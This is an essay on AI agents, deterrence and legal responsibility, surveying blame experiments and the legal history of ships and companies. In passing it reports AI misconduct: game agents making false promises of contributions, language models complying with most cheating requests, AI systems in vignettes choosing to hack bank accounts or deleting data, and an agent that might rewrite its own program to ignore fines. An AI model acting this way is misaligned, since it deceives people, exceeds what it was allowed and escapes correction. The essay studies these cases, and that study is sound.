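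The court can avoid the problem by fining the operator, who can't set her own dislike of losing 60,000 euros to zero. This gives her a reason to keep w at a sensible value, so that the program doesn't run up fines for her. Bryson had already concluded that people should answer for their machines, because otherwise they would evade responsibility. The inequality gives a separate reason, which would hold even if nobody used a machine as an excuse.

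### How Bryson's position changed

In 2018 Bryson thought a society could make a machine a moral agent but shouldn't. By 2025 she and Schmitz were writing that digital systems "can never be rationally treated as either legal or moral agents".

The word "rationally" keeps part of the older view. A society could declare a shopping agent responsible, just as a village could whip its river. But Schmitz and Bryson assume that the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve a society, and penalising things that penalties can't deter doesn't do that.

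This fills a gap in the 2018 account, because responsiveness to penalty can explain why a landlord is responsible for her actions and a shopping agent isn't. But it also makes responsibility depend on a fact about the agent, so Bryson has moved some way towards the capacity theorists. The capacity she and Schmitz require is still social. They say disputes about consciousness and pain, which nobody knows how to measure, are not particularly relevant to it.

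The 2025 position also seems to rule out Bryson's earlier exception for machines too complex to control in a simpler way. In a later and blunter blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson calls two of her best-known older papers early work and holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. She adds that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". This objection differs from the one about deterrence, because a company that could manufacture responsible parties could make as many as it found useful, even if each responded perfectly to fines.

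The ease of editing software doesn't prove that penalties can never deter artificial agents. Software is easy to edit partly because companies build it that way, and engineers might one day seal an agent's aversion to fines in hardware that only a regulator can open. Schmitz and Bryson think that even a system whose motivation nobody could tamper with would be a poor candidate for a government office. People can keep one another in check because they have roughly equal power and similar biological motives, whereas someone can scale up or alter a digital system almost instantly. Offices also benefit from employing people with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question a bad order. Models expensive enough for their loss to matter are too few to supply that variety.

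These are good reasons to keep software out of a ministry's chain of command, but they apply less to a sealed agent that buys heaters. The argument about editing implies that we shouldn't rely on penalising a system while somebody can easily remove its aversion to the penalty.

### Penalties during training

Engineers have penalised software in reinforcement learning for years. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put simulated agents in a world with 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every later berry began to yield 1 point instead of 4. The delay made it very hard for the agents to learn which berry was poisonous.

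In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that the others could see. They could then hit it with a beam that took away 35 points, the value of nearly nine berries. An agent lost 20 points each time it used the beam but gained 35 if it hit a marked agent, a net gain of 15. Agents benefited from having this taboo. They learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably when a second taboo covered a harmless berry, at least in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues had expected that a pointless rule might help by giving agents more practice at punishing.

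The experimenters wrote those taboos themselves, whereas in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) the agents' own behaviour determined what counted as an offence. Each agent learned to predict what the group would punish from a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances. It earned extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction and lost reward for punishing anything else. In one game, the agents planted red, green or blue berries, which grew faster when one colour predominated. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries, and the other half from green. Agents punished one another with a beam. One hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removed it for 25 steps and took away 10 points.

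Over 20 runs, these groups settled on a dominant colour more often than groups without the norm-learning component, and collected more reward even after penalties were deducted. They didn't punish any less, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour. Some groups enforced planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred. In a second game, the benefit was smaller when each agent could learn only from punishments it had seen itself. It also faded if the agents kept revising their idea of an offence throughout training, possibly because they stopped seeing examples of an offence once it had died out and unlearned how to recognise it. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this by freezing the part of each agent that recognised offences partway through training.

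Penalties clearly can produce avoidance in software, though there is little reason to believe that losing 35 points hurts. The avoidance can last until someone retrains the program. But the researchers set the size of the loss, made the agents pursue points, and chose when part of them would stop learning. Changing the 35 to zero would have removed the deterrent, just as the operator of the trading program removes it by setting w to zero. A penalty of this kind is a way of making an agent that behaves well. A court can't do the same by fining a finished program that has stopped learning.

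Agents can also learn rules without being penalised. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred norms by watching experienced agents. The paper's discussion separates learning what a norm requires from having a motive to follow it, and suggests that agents with no built-in reason to avoid breaking a norm might still comply if they learned to expect punishment. For language models, the motive is the more interesting question, because their training text already contains an enormous number of rules.

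### Penalties in games between language models

Researchers usually study that motive with a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the others give everything ends with 44. People typically start by giving about half and then give less over time. When they can pay to penalise one another by removing tokens, giving recovers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes its human comparison from experiments in which final-round contributions were 3.0 tokens without penalties and 15.2 with them.

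In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play a game of 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed penalties and rewards and a group that didn't. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or penalise it by three. The table compares some of the results with those of an earlier experiment with people.

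| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with penalties | Penalties for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents gave as much as people did and mostly joined the same group, but they rarely punished anyone. They may have given generously to avoid penalties, to earn rewards, or because the model tends to be generous in such games anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the agents chose their own group. One o1-mini agent explained that it gave nothing because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. This suggests that penalties could deter it, although its stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

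Teo compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5 with and without penalties. Final-round contributions were lower at every size when penalties were available, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. But at three of the sizes, the models mostly punished the players who had given most. An agent that loses tokens for being generous has no reason to become more generous, so these results are better evidence that the models punish badly than that penalties fail to deter. The largest model is more informative, because it tended to punish stingy players and its contributions still fell from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. The study is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, and its software counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

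In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played 20 rounds. In some cases one of the five was a manager that could see each contribution and take up to 30 tokens a round in total from the other four. An agent that kept all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them gained 13.6. By the inequality, a lone free-rider that was sure to lose 30 should contribute. But if all four workers kept everything, the manager could take only 7.5 from each on average, and free-riding would still leave them better off on average.

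Agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of cases without a manager and in 100 percent with one. Qwen Plus agents went from zero to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the group got its manager, but kept promising contributions that they didn't make. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets defectors to contribute. But only the managed agents could message one another. In a separate experiment without managers, messaging alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent, so it could account for most of the increase in the managed groups.

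The results are also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of cases in one experiment without managers or messages, but in 55.5 percent in another that appears to have used the same conditions. Each condition had only five trials, and the paper gives no estimate of the variation between trials.

A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five models and could always talk. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that didn't. This is some evidence that managers restrain a model inclined to free-ride. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from penalties, because the groups elected their managers, who could also hand out rewards.

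The prompt in this study told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Losing tokens may have affected the agents' behaviour only because of that instruction, which an operator could delete. A follow-up study could easily tell half the agents that penalties don't count and test whether managers still affect their behaviour.

### Fining an agent that keeps running

Schmitz and Bryson's argument is mainly about a third situation, in which an outsider penalises a finished agent that goes on working. Penalties in training come from the developers, and a penalty in a game matters only until the game ends. A court wants an offender to remember a fine, but in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each agent could see only its own last five rounds, so a penalty from round 3 had vanished from its history by round 9.

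Dana's agent could remember a penalty because it keeps a file of notes. If a consumer authority took 50 euros from the agent's purchasing account, the agent could record the reason and consult the note before buying the next heater. It might then avoid recalled goods for years. But Dana could delete the note, or add that fines are a normal cost of business.

She can't change the underlying model, though, because she only rents it. If the company has trained the model to refuse recalled products whatever a customer says, her instructions may have no effect. A user may therefore be unable to remove an aversion that the developer could remove, so a court that wants the aversion to last should put pressure on the developer. Schmitz and Bryson write as though operators and developers were equally free to edit a system, which is truer of a program that an office runs on its own computers than of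 a service it buys.

Researchers could test for deterrence by fining such an agent, using money it needs for its work, then following its purchases for several months and comparing it with an agent that lost the same amount by accident. If only the fined agent became more careful, and did so with unsafe cots as well as heaters, that would be evidence of deterrence. The researchers could then pay an engineer to remove the effect and record how long it took. A few minutes would support Schmitz and Bryson, while several months would suggest that some software is harder to edit than they assume.

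### Whether a penalty has to hurt

Schmitz and Bryson say that people respond to penalties partly because they can suffer. They note that an office needs only this responsiveness from its staff, but that the responsiveness depends on characteristics that many people think make something a moral patient. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants machines that we can punish, because a machine that a penalty hurts is probably a moral patient whose welfare we have to worry about, while a penalty that doesn't hurt may not deter.

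The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than it looks, because the berry-eating agents learned to avoid penalties that, as far as anyone can tell, they didn't feel. Losses can still shape the behaviour of software that feels nothing, but the software has no protection against someone changing how much those losses count. Adding a capacity for pain would not obviously provide that protection, since engineers who can install it can presumably remove it, or the operator can switch it off before a trial.

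The first half isn't decisive either, because being a moral patient doesn't exempt anyone from punishment. Courts send adults to prison even though they can suffer, but nobody created those adults in order to have someone to punish. Building a machine that suffers so that fines will work on it would add suffering for very little benefit, since we could fine its makers instead. Each copy the company ran would add another sufferer. Bryson advised in 2018 against building machines to which we would owe anything, and here that seems right.

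The philosopher Ryan Tonkens had raised a related worry about machines that follow Kant's ethics. Kant held that we must never treat a rational being merely as a means, and Tonkens argued that people who built a rational, moral machine to serve their own purposes would be breaking this rule. Alejandro Rosas disputed his argument in *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines* (2012). The title refers to Kant's idea of a will that nothing tempts away from what is right, and which therefore needs no commands. Such a will wouldn't need penalties either. In the inequality, the gain g from an offence would be zero, so even a tiny penalty would be enough. Engineers who could reliably build such a machine would have little need to deter it, and if they built it badly, penalties would need to deter the engineers instead.

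### Companies feel nothing but respond to fines

Companies cannot be imprisoned or feel pain, yet many check their products more carefully when fines rise. Deterrence therefore does not require the penalised party to feel pain. It may not require permanence either, since shareholders can replace a company's directors, rewrite its aims, split it in two or dissolve it. Most of what Schmitz and Bryson say about how easily people can alter software also applies to companies.

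The usual explanation is that a fine on a company deters the people who own and run it. Owners lose money, and a manager who caused the loss may lose her bonus or her job, so she has reason to make sure someone checks for recalls. This fits Schmitz and Bryson's argument, because the aversion to penalties belongs to humans and nobody can edit it out of them. Bryson is consistent on this point, since she writes in her blog post that "corporations are also not people".

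A company whose owners have little to lose is as hard to deter as the trading program. If the heater trader trades through a small company that has only 20,000 euros, and its owners aren't liable for its debts, a fine can take at most 20,000 euros. With a one in five chance of getting caught, the expected cost is 4,000 euros, well below the gain of 10,000. The owners have lowered c without changing anyone's feelings. A court can respond by pursuing the owners personally or by requiring the company to hold more money or insurance, and it could apply similar rules to an agent's operator.

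Fining an account that the agent's operator has to refill would work in much the same way. The agent might be the named defendant, but the fine would deter the operator. Penalising an agent in this sense is compatible with everything Schmitz and Bryson say about deterrence, though they would still object to calling the agent responsible.

The comparison fails for the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues describe, which pays its own server bills after its owner dies. No manager would lose a bonus if a court fined it. But if its program works to keep its balance above zero, a large enough fine could change what it does, and there is no operator left to make the program ignore the fine. A hacker could still do so, as could the agent if it can rewrite its own program. Even so, the argument that editing a program can defeat a penalty is weakest here, because it depends mostly on someone being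 in charge of the machine. When someone is in charge, that person is usually the one a court should fine.

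## Experiments on whom people blame when machines cause harm

If a society decides who is responsible, as Bryson says, it matters whom people blame. Her fear that makers will use their machines as an excuse is also partly a prediction about how ordinary people will react. Psychologists have studied both questions, usually by having people read short stories, called vignettes, and answer questions about them. They change a detail between versions, such as whether the culprit is a person or a program, and compare the answers.

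### Whether people blame machines

Lima and colleagues used the cases of 100 real defendants from Florida whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. In one experiment, 200 Americans judged advisers that had recommended granting or refusing bail. In another, 194 judged the decision-makers instead. Each participant read eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI program in the role, and rated statements about responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

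Participants gave the human and the program similar ratings for causing the result, deserving blame and owing compensation. But they agreed more strongly, by at least 0.2 points on each measure, that the human had the task, the authority, the skills and the obligation to do the job properly. It seems strange to blame the program as much as the human while seeing the job as less its own. Participants may have done so partly because they were reluctant to blame anyone, since blame and liability got the lowest ratings for both humans and programs.

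Participants agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and they expected this of an AI decision-maker about as much as of a human one. Bryson defines a moral agent without specifying which of these judgments counts. A society could demand reasons from a bail program without thinking it owed the defendant anything.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, looked more closely at what makes people blame a machine. Their 513 American participants each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions the season was dry and many local people became ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the pollution and nobody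 suffered.

Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in blame, excluding variation explained by the other factors, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4 percent. Participants were also willing to say that the robot "knew", even when they could choose a more cautious phrase such as "had information". They seem to have credited the robot with knowledge and blamed it accordingly, though capacity theorists might object. So even if society has the final say, people decide whom to blame partly by looking at an agent's abilities.

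The robot did get less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill. More surprisingly, a robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, so when there are actual victims they look for a human who is truly responsible. Bryson would welcome that, but the questions were only about Jarvis, so we don't know whether participants blamed the farming company instead. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.047) and needs repeating.

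Five more recent experiments, reported in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a larger difference between people and machines. British and American participants read about a bank theft and rated blame from 0 to 100. When a person asked an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack bank accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 74. When the roles were reversed, they rated the blame of the person who hacked the accounts at 94. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had mixed results. For example, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, but blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

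### Whether blaming the machine spares anyone

None of this shows whether blaming a machine reduces blame for the people behind it. To find out, researchers could tell one group that Dana bought the recalled heater herself, a second that a human assistant bought it for her, and a third that her shopping agent did, then compare how much each group blamed Dana. Participants would need to rate each party on a separate scale, because if the ratings had to add up to 100 percent, any blame for the machine would automatically reduce the blame for someone else.

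In the first study of *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 participants read about incidents such as a photo program labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas, then divided responsibility among those involved. On average they gave the AI 8 percent, the programmer 40 percent, the company 35 percent and the government 17 percent. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI held it more responsible. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company, with no significant change for the programmer or the government.

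Because the total was fixed, blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less, but not necessarily the company. Participants may also have attributed more of a mind to the AI because they were inclined to excuse the company. In later experiments, Joo had some participants read about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film, and concluded that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. This supports Schmitz and Bryson's worry about products with friendly voices, but the AI received only 8 percent of the blame on average.

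Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so participants could blame everybody heavily. The table shows how much participants blamed the AI and its user in four versions of the bank theft.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
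| The user asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a second program carries it out | 70 for the model, 79 for the program | 28 |

The user gets much less blame in the second version than in the first, which is reasonable because asking for money is less bad than ordering a theft. In the last version, the user does exactly the same thing as in the second but gets 28 points of blame instead of 50, apparently because the story now describes the AI as two programs. This is more worrying, because a company could take advantage of it by describing its product as a chain of separate agents. However, the two versions come from separate experiments, and the participants in the later one were about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

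Another experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests, or had run them and ignored the results. Participants blamed the user less than they had when the story didn't mention a developer, especially when the user had only asked for money. They blamed the AI about as much as before. They also saw the developer as a major cause of the theft, even though the AI had carried it out. This counts against Bryson's claim that making a machine responsible disavows the responsibility of its makers, because participants held both the AI and the developer responsible. But we can't tell whether they would have blamed the developer more for selling an ordinary tool, because every version included the AI.

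### What happens when people can no longer blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, let people blame an AI and then took that option away. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. In one of the cases, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who paid enough attention in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

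A few explained why. One juror gave the AI 65 percent for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it hadn't been directly involved in the deletion. Bryson fears this reaction. Another juror blamed an AI for deleting the files but added that it could delete them only if its deployer's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't bear fault because the law doesn't treat it as a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41. The third lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

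The victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the blame in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent). Much of this is arithmetic, because if the AI drops out and everyone else's share grows in proportion, the victim and the user automatically have more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted how often the victim or the user gained more than this proportional increase, which happened in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

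So persuading people to stop blaming machines wouldn't necessarily make them blame companies. Some would blame the person who typed the instructions, or the person who got hurt. But the experiment had no control group that divided the blame twice with the AI on the list both times. People often change their answers when asked a question again, so we don't know how much of the shift in blame came from removing the AI.

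The jurors later saw how their percentages affected what the victim would receive. Some learned of rules under which one percentage point can completely change the payout, such as a rule that a victim who is 50 percent at fault gets nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold. Jurors who put some of the AI's fault on a victim therefore seem unlikely to move it back just because it costs the victim money.

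Using a machine can also make people blame the user more. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in which 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged users who had produced harmful text with or without a language model. British participants put more blame on those who had used a model. Perhaps they thought relying on a model was careless or made the harm too easy. A landlord who lets an agent choose her tenant's heater might face the same criticism.

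In other situations, people blame humans less when a machine is involved. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites work by Daniel Shank and others in which people faulted a human monitoring an AI less than a human working alone. The same work found that people tend to fault an AI less than a human for wrongdoing. If both are true in the same case, some of the blame falls on no one. For Bryson that would be nearly as bad as blaming the machine, because the maker would still be held less responsible.

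### Whether delegators get lighter punishments

Feier and colleagues measured people's reactions with money, because ratings on a scale cost nothing. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each then decided whether to use their own answers or an alternative set, which came from another participant for some people and, for others, from an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. The experimenters picked one answer at random, and if it was wrong, a third person missed out on a payment. That person set in advance, for each possible outcome, how much to add to or take from the decision-maker's pay, up to 4 euros either way.

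On average, people gave a small reward even for failure. In the group with the algorithm, decision-makers received 0.85 euros when their own answer was wrong and 1.30 euros when they had relied on the algorithm and it was wrong, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In the group with human delegates, the amounts were 0.73 and 0.83 euros, which did not differ significantly. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

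The results don't fully support that conclusion. A significant difference in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and the paper doesn't test this directly. A rough calculation from its figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. When the answer was right, people who relied on the algorithm also got 0.32 euros more than those who relied on themselves, although this difference wasn't significant. Participants may have slightly preferred decision-makers who used the algorithm, whether or not the answer was right.

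The participants also did not take advantage of the supposed leniency. They delegated to the algorithm in 56 percent of cases and to a human in 46 percent, which was not a significant difference. A company with lawyers and a press office might learn to shift blame to an algorithm faster than students with ten puzzles to solve. But Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which decision-makers also shifted blame by delegating to a human.

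*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a related test in which a language model made decisions for a participant's partner, either because the partner had chosen to let it or because it had taken over at random. Participants behaved about equally generously in the two situations, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour, so they apparently didn't penalise a partner for choosing to delegate. This doesn't show that they would be lenient towards someone whose model had harmed them.

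### Cheating through a machine

A person who expects to feel less guilty may behave worse, whether or not others would blame him less. In the first experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans each had ten die rolls to report. They were paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest.

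The others had to leave the reporting to a program. When they had to specify which number to report for each possible roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. When they only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. A second experiment let people decide whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved similarly.

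Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to ask for one. But the dial may exaggerate this effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, and some may not have understood what the middle settings would do. The fall from 95 to 75 percent is smaller but more convincing, because those participants had to spell out any false reports they wanted.

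For Bryson, it matters whether a machine makes this worse than a human assistant would. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the model. In a similar experiment about declaring taxable income, people wanted the machine to declare 82.9 percent of it and the human 85 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. How people give instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether they give them to a machine.

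Humans and machines differed much more in whether they followed the instructions. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A landlord who asks a human assistant to hide a recall notice risks a refusal and creates a witness. If software carries out the request instead, she can do more harm without needing anyone else to agree.

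Machines don't always make people behave worse. In an experiment that Feier and colleagues cite, people who shared a decision about how to divide money felt about as responsible and guilty whether their partner was a machine or a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group could lose its money if members contributed too little. The same paper cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. The machine was the one being cheated, so people may have felt that they had no victim.

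### The wish to punish a machine

John Danaher has argued that people instinctively look for somebody to punish when they see harm, and that there is no suitable target when a robot causes it. He calls this the retribution gap. Feier and colleagues mention a possible example from Arizona, where people attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after one of the cars killed a woman in 2018. The passengers had nothing to do with her death. It's unclear whether the attackers wanted to punish the cars, frighten the company or get the cars off their streets.

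Joo cites research in which people who thought an AI was better able to think and plan were more inclined to punish it, though they may not have expected the punishment to do any good. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may turn to a human because unplugging a guilty robot in public can't warn other robots. If so, people share some of Schmitz and Bryson's doubts about deterrence, but participants in the experiment with Jarvis weren't asked about punishment.

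A study could ask the injured student's neighbours whether they want the shopping agent deleted, whether they think this would make other agents more careful, and how large a fine the developer should pay. It could ask half of them about the fine first. If people who have just chosen to delete the agent set smaller fines than those asked about the fine first, punishing machines would let a developer calm the public and pay less. If the fines are the same, the wish to punish machines may be harmless, even if deleting the agent does little good.

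### How much public opinion can settle

Nearly all these experiments used invented cases, and most recruited people online. In an invented case, the reader learns exactly who knew what. When a machine causes a real fire, the company controls much of that information and has lawyers to help present it, so people might judge it less harshly than they do in a survey. They might judge it more harshly if they knew the victim. Lima and colleagues' participants were younger and better educated than the American population, and about 59 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 33 percent of the public.

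The cultural range is also narrow, since most participants were American or British. The experiment in four countries gives some reason to expect differences elsewhere. In that experiment, fine-tuning a language model on the user's earlier writing generally made no significant difference to how much people blamed the user for harmful text, but the Chinese participants were a partial exception. Bryson expects societies to differ over machines, so she couldn't learn what any one society recognises from an average across countries.

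An opinion survey may not measure what a society recognises, because societies also hold people responsible through courts, contracts, employers and families. About a third of the mock jurors blamed an AI at least once, but if a third of people in a society blamed software and no court or insurer did, it would be unclear whether that society held software responsible. Bryson doesn't say how many people have to agree, or whose agreement matters most.

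Stuart and Kneer argue that if blaming machines becomes widespread, it will eventually gain moral and legal significance, even if it rests on a philosophical mistake. This follows almost directly from Bryson's definition, but she could still criticise a society for choosing to blame machines, as she could criticise the village that blames its river.

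## What the law's treatment of ships, companies and AI shows

Courts have long treated ships, cartwheels and companies as answerable for harm, although none of them has a mind. As Bryson says, a society that can make a ship answerable by recognising it as a defendant could presumably do the same with a machine. But when a court rules against a ship, somebody has to pay, and the ruling does good only if the money reaches a victim or the loss makes someone more careful.

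### Suing a ship

In 1840 the captain of the *Malek Adhel*, an armed merchant brig on its way from New York to Mexico, stopped and attacked several ships. The brig's owners had sent him to trade and knew nothing about the attacks. The United States seized the brig, and in 1844 the Supreme Court upheld its forfeiture, though the owners got their cargo back. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treats the vessel as the offender, whatever its owner has done.

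A claim of this kind is an action *in rem*, Latin for "against the thing". Most arise from more ordinary events, such as a ship damaging a pier. The pier's owner can ask a court to arrest the ship in port. The shipowner usually pays or provides security to get it back, and if he doesn't, the court sells it. The loss falls on the shipowner or his insurer, so he has a reason to hire a better captain.

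Lawyers disagree about whether the ship itself is responsible. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) counts ships among the non-human things that are already legal persons, and some American cases support this view. In *The China* (1868), a ship leaving New York had to take a local pilot, whose carelessness caused a collision, and the Supreme Court held the ship liable. In 1901 the Court held that an owner is not personally liable for a pilot whom the law forces on him. A ship can therefore be liable for money that nobody owes personally. The owner still pays to avoid losing the ship, but he didn't choose the pilot, so he can learn little from the loss.

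English judges have rejected the idea that a ship is a defendant in its own right. India had won a small claim in an Indian court over missing artillery shells, and then brought a much larger claim in England by suing another of the shipping company's vessels. If the ship itself were the defendant, the English claim would have been against a different party. In 1997 the House of Lords dismissed the English claim because both claims were really against the company. The second ship hadn't carried the shells, so it is also hard to see how it could have been responsible for anything.

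Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, agree that suing a thing doesn't make it responsible. One of their examples is *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Suing property gives a court power over it even if the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. This also seems the better explanation of the American ship cases. Story called the vessel the offender to explain why innocent owners could lose their brig, but only the owners lost anything.

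### Forfeited objects

In England, from the Middle Ages until 1846, an object or animal that caused a person's death became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The inquest jury valued the deodand, such as a cart or horse, and the owner had to pay that amount to the Crown or to a local lord who had acquired the right to it. According to Alexander and colleagues, people sometimes thought such objects contained evil spirits.

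The owner bore the loss even if he had been careful, and the dead person's family had no right to the money. A deodand could make owners more careful, but they risked losing no more than the value of the object, so someone whose cartwheel had killed a child might owe a few shillings.

Railways made deodands expensive. After a train hit a landslip at Sonning in 1841, killing several passengers, an inquest jury set a deodand of 1,000 pounds on the engine and trucks. Juries had begun to use the supposed guilt of a locomotive to punish a company, though judges threw out many of the larger awards on technical grounds. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave families the right to sue whoever had wrongfully caused a death. The money then went to the bereaved, and the claim was openly against a person or a company.

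### Companies

In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for paying illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The trial court had fined the company $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000. Convicting the company didn't excuse the manager, which counts against Bryson's claim that making a new party responsible disavows the responsibility of the people behind it.

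A company has no mind in which to form a guilty intention. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts convict companies anyway, for example by combining what various employees knew. A fine leaves the shareholders poorer, though customers may bear some of it through higher prices. It is hard to measure how often fines make managers more careful, because nobody records the offences that fines prevent.

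Shareholders, like the owners of the heater trader's small company, also have limited liability, so they normally don't have to pay their company's debts. Courts can sometimes hold them liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they seldom do.

Even a river that is a legal person depends on people. According to Alexander and colleagues, the legal person is an organisation, connected with a group of humans, that has rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the water itself. With ships, deodands and companies, there was also a human who could lose money and behave differently next time. Lawmakers who make a machine a legal person need to check that someone is still in that position.

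### Legal persons that escape their obligations

*Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which Bryson wrote with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, accepts that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. A legal person is anything that has rights or duties in law, and a legal system can give these to anything. It can also give them separately, as Leibo and colleagues later argued. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think lawmakers should ask of each right or duty whether giving it to a machine would serve the people the law already protects.

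A legal right or duty may have no effect if nobody can enforce it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, which works because the constitution also lets anyone sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this provision to stop a road-widening project that was damaging a watershed. The United Nations' duties are harder to enforce. In the late 1940s the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring claims against states, but half a century passed before it was clear that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches. Even in 2017 there was no reliable way to sue an international organisation.

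Their most worrying example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to influence the price of tin. The Council ran up large debts and couldn't pay them after the price collapsed in 1985. The House of Lords held that the creditors had made their contracts with the Council and couldn't collect from the states that created it.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect people to use machine persons in the same way. A company could give its riskiest work to a machine and leave anyone the machine injured to sue the machine. A court might hold the company liable instead, but if the machine ran itself, there might be nobody else to hold liable. A court can still imprison a human offender who has no money, and his victim may at least get an apology, but neither prison nor an apology is much use with a machine.

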